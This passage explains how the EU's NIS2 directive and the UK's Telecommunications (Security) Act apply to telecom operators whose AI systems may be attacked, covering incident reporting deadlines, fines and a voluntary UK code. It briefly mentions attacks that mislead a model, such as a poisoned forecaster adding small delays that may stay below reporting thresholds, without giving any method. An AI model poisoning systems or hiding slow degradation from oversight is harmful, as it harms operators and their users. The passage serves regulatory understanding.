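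NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, applies to public telecom operators whether or not they use AI. Through national laws, it requires them to manage risks to their systems, including risks from suppliers, and to plan for incidents and recovery. Their management must approve and oversee these measures. The directive has no specific rules on attacks that mislead a model, so each operator has to decide whether its risk analysis should include them.

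Operators must report an incident if it causes or could cause severe disruption. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within about a month. In the early warning, they must state whether they suspect a malicious act, which may be hard to judge, as the Cloudflare outage suggests. A slow attack that adds a few milliseconds of delay may never reach the reporting threshold.

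The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act's high-risk category. Its government instead published a voluntary code of practice for AI cybersecurity, and the European baseline standard builds on that code, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

The UK's binding rules are in its telecom law. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 requires providers to identify and reduce the risk of security compromises, which include anything that compromises a network's availability, performance or functionality. A poisoned forecaster that slows a service could therefore fall under the Act even if it is not a safety component. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a provider up to 10% of its relevant turnover. Under NIS2, the maximum fine for larger telecom operators must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.
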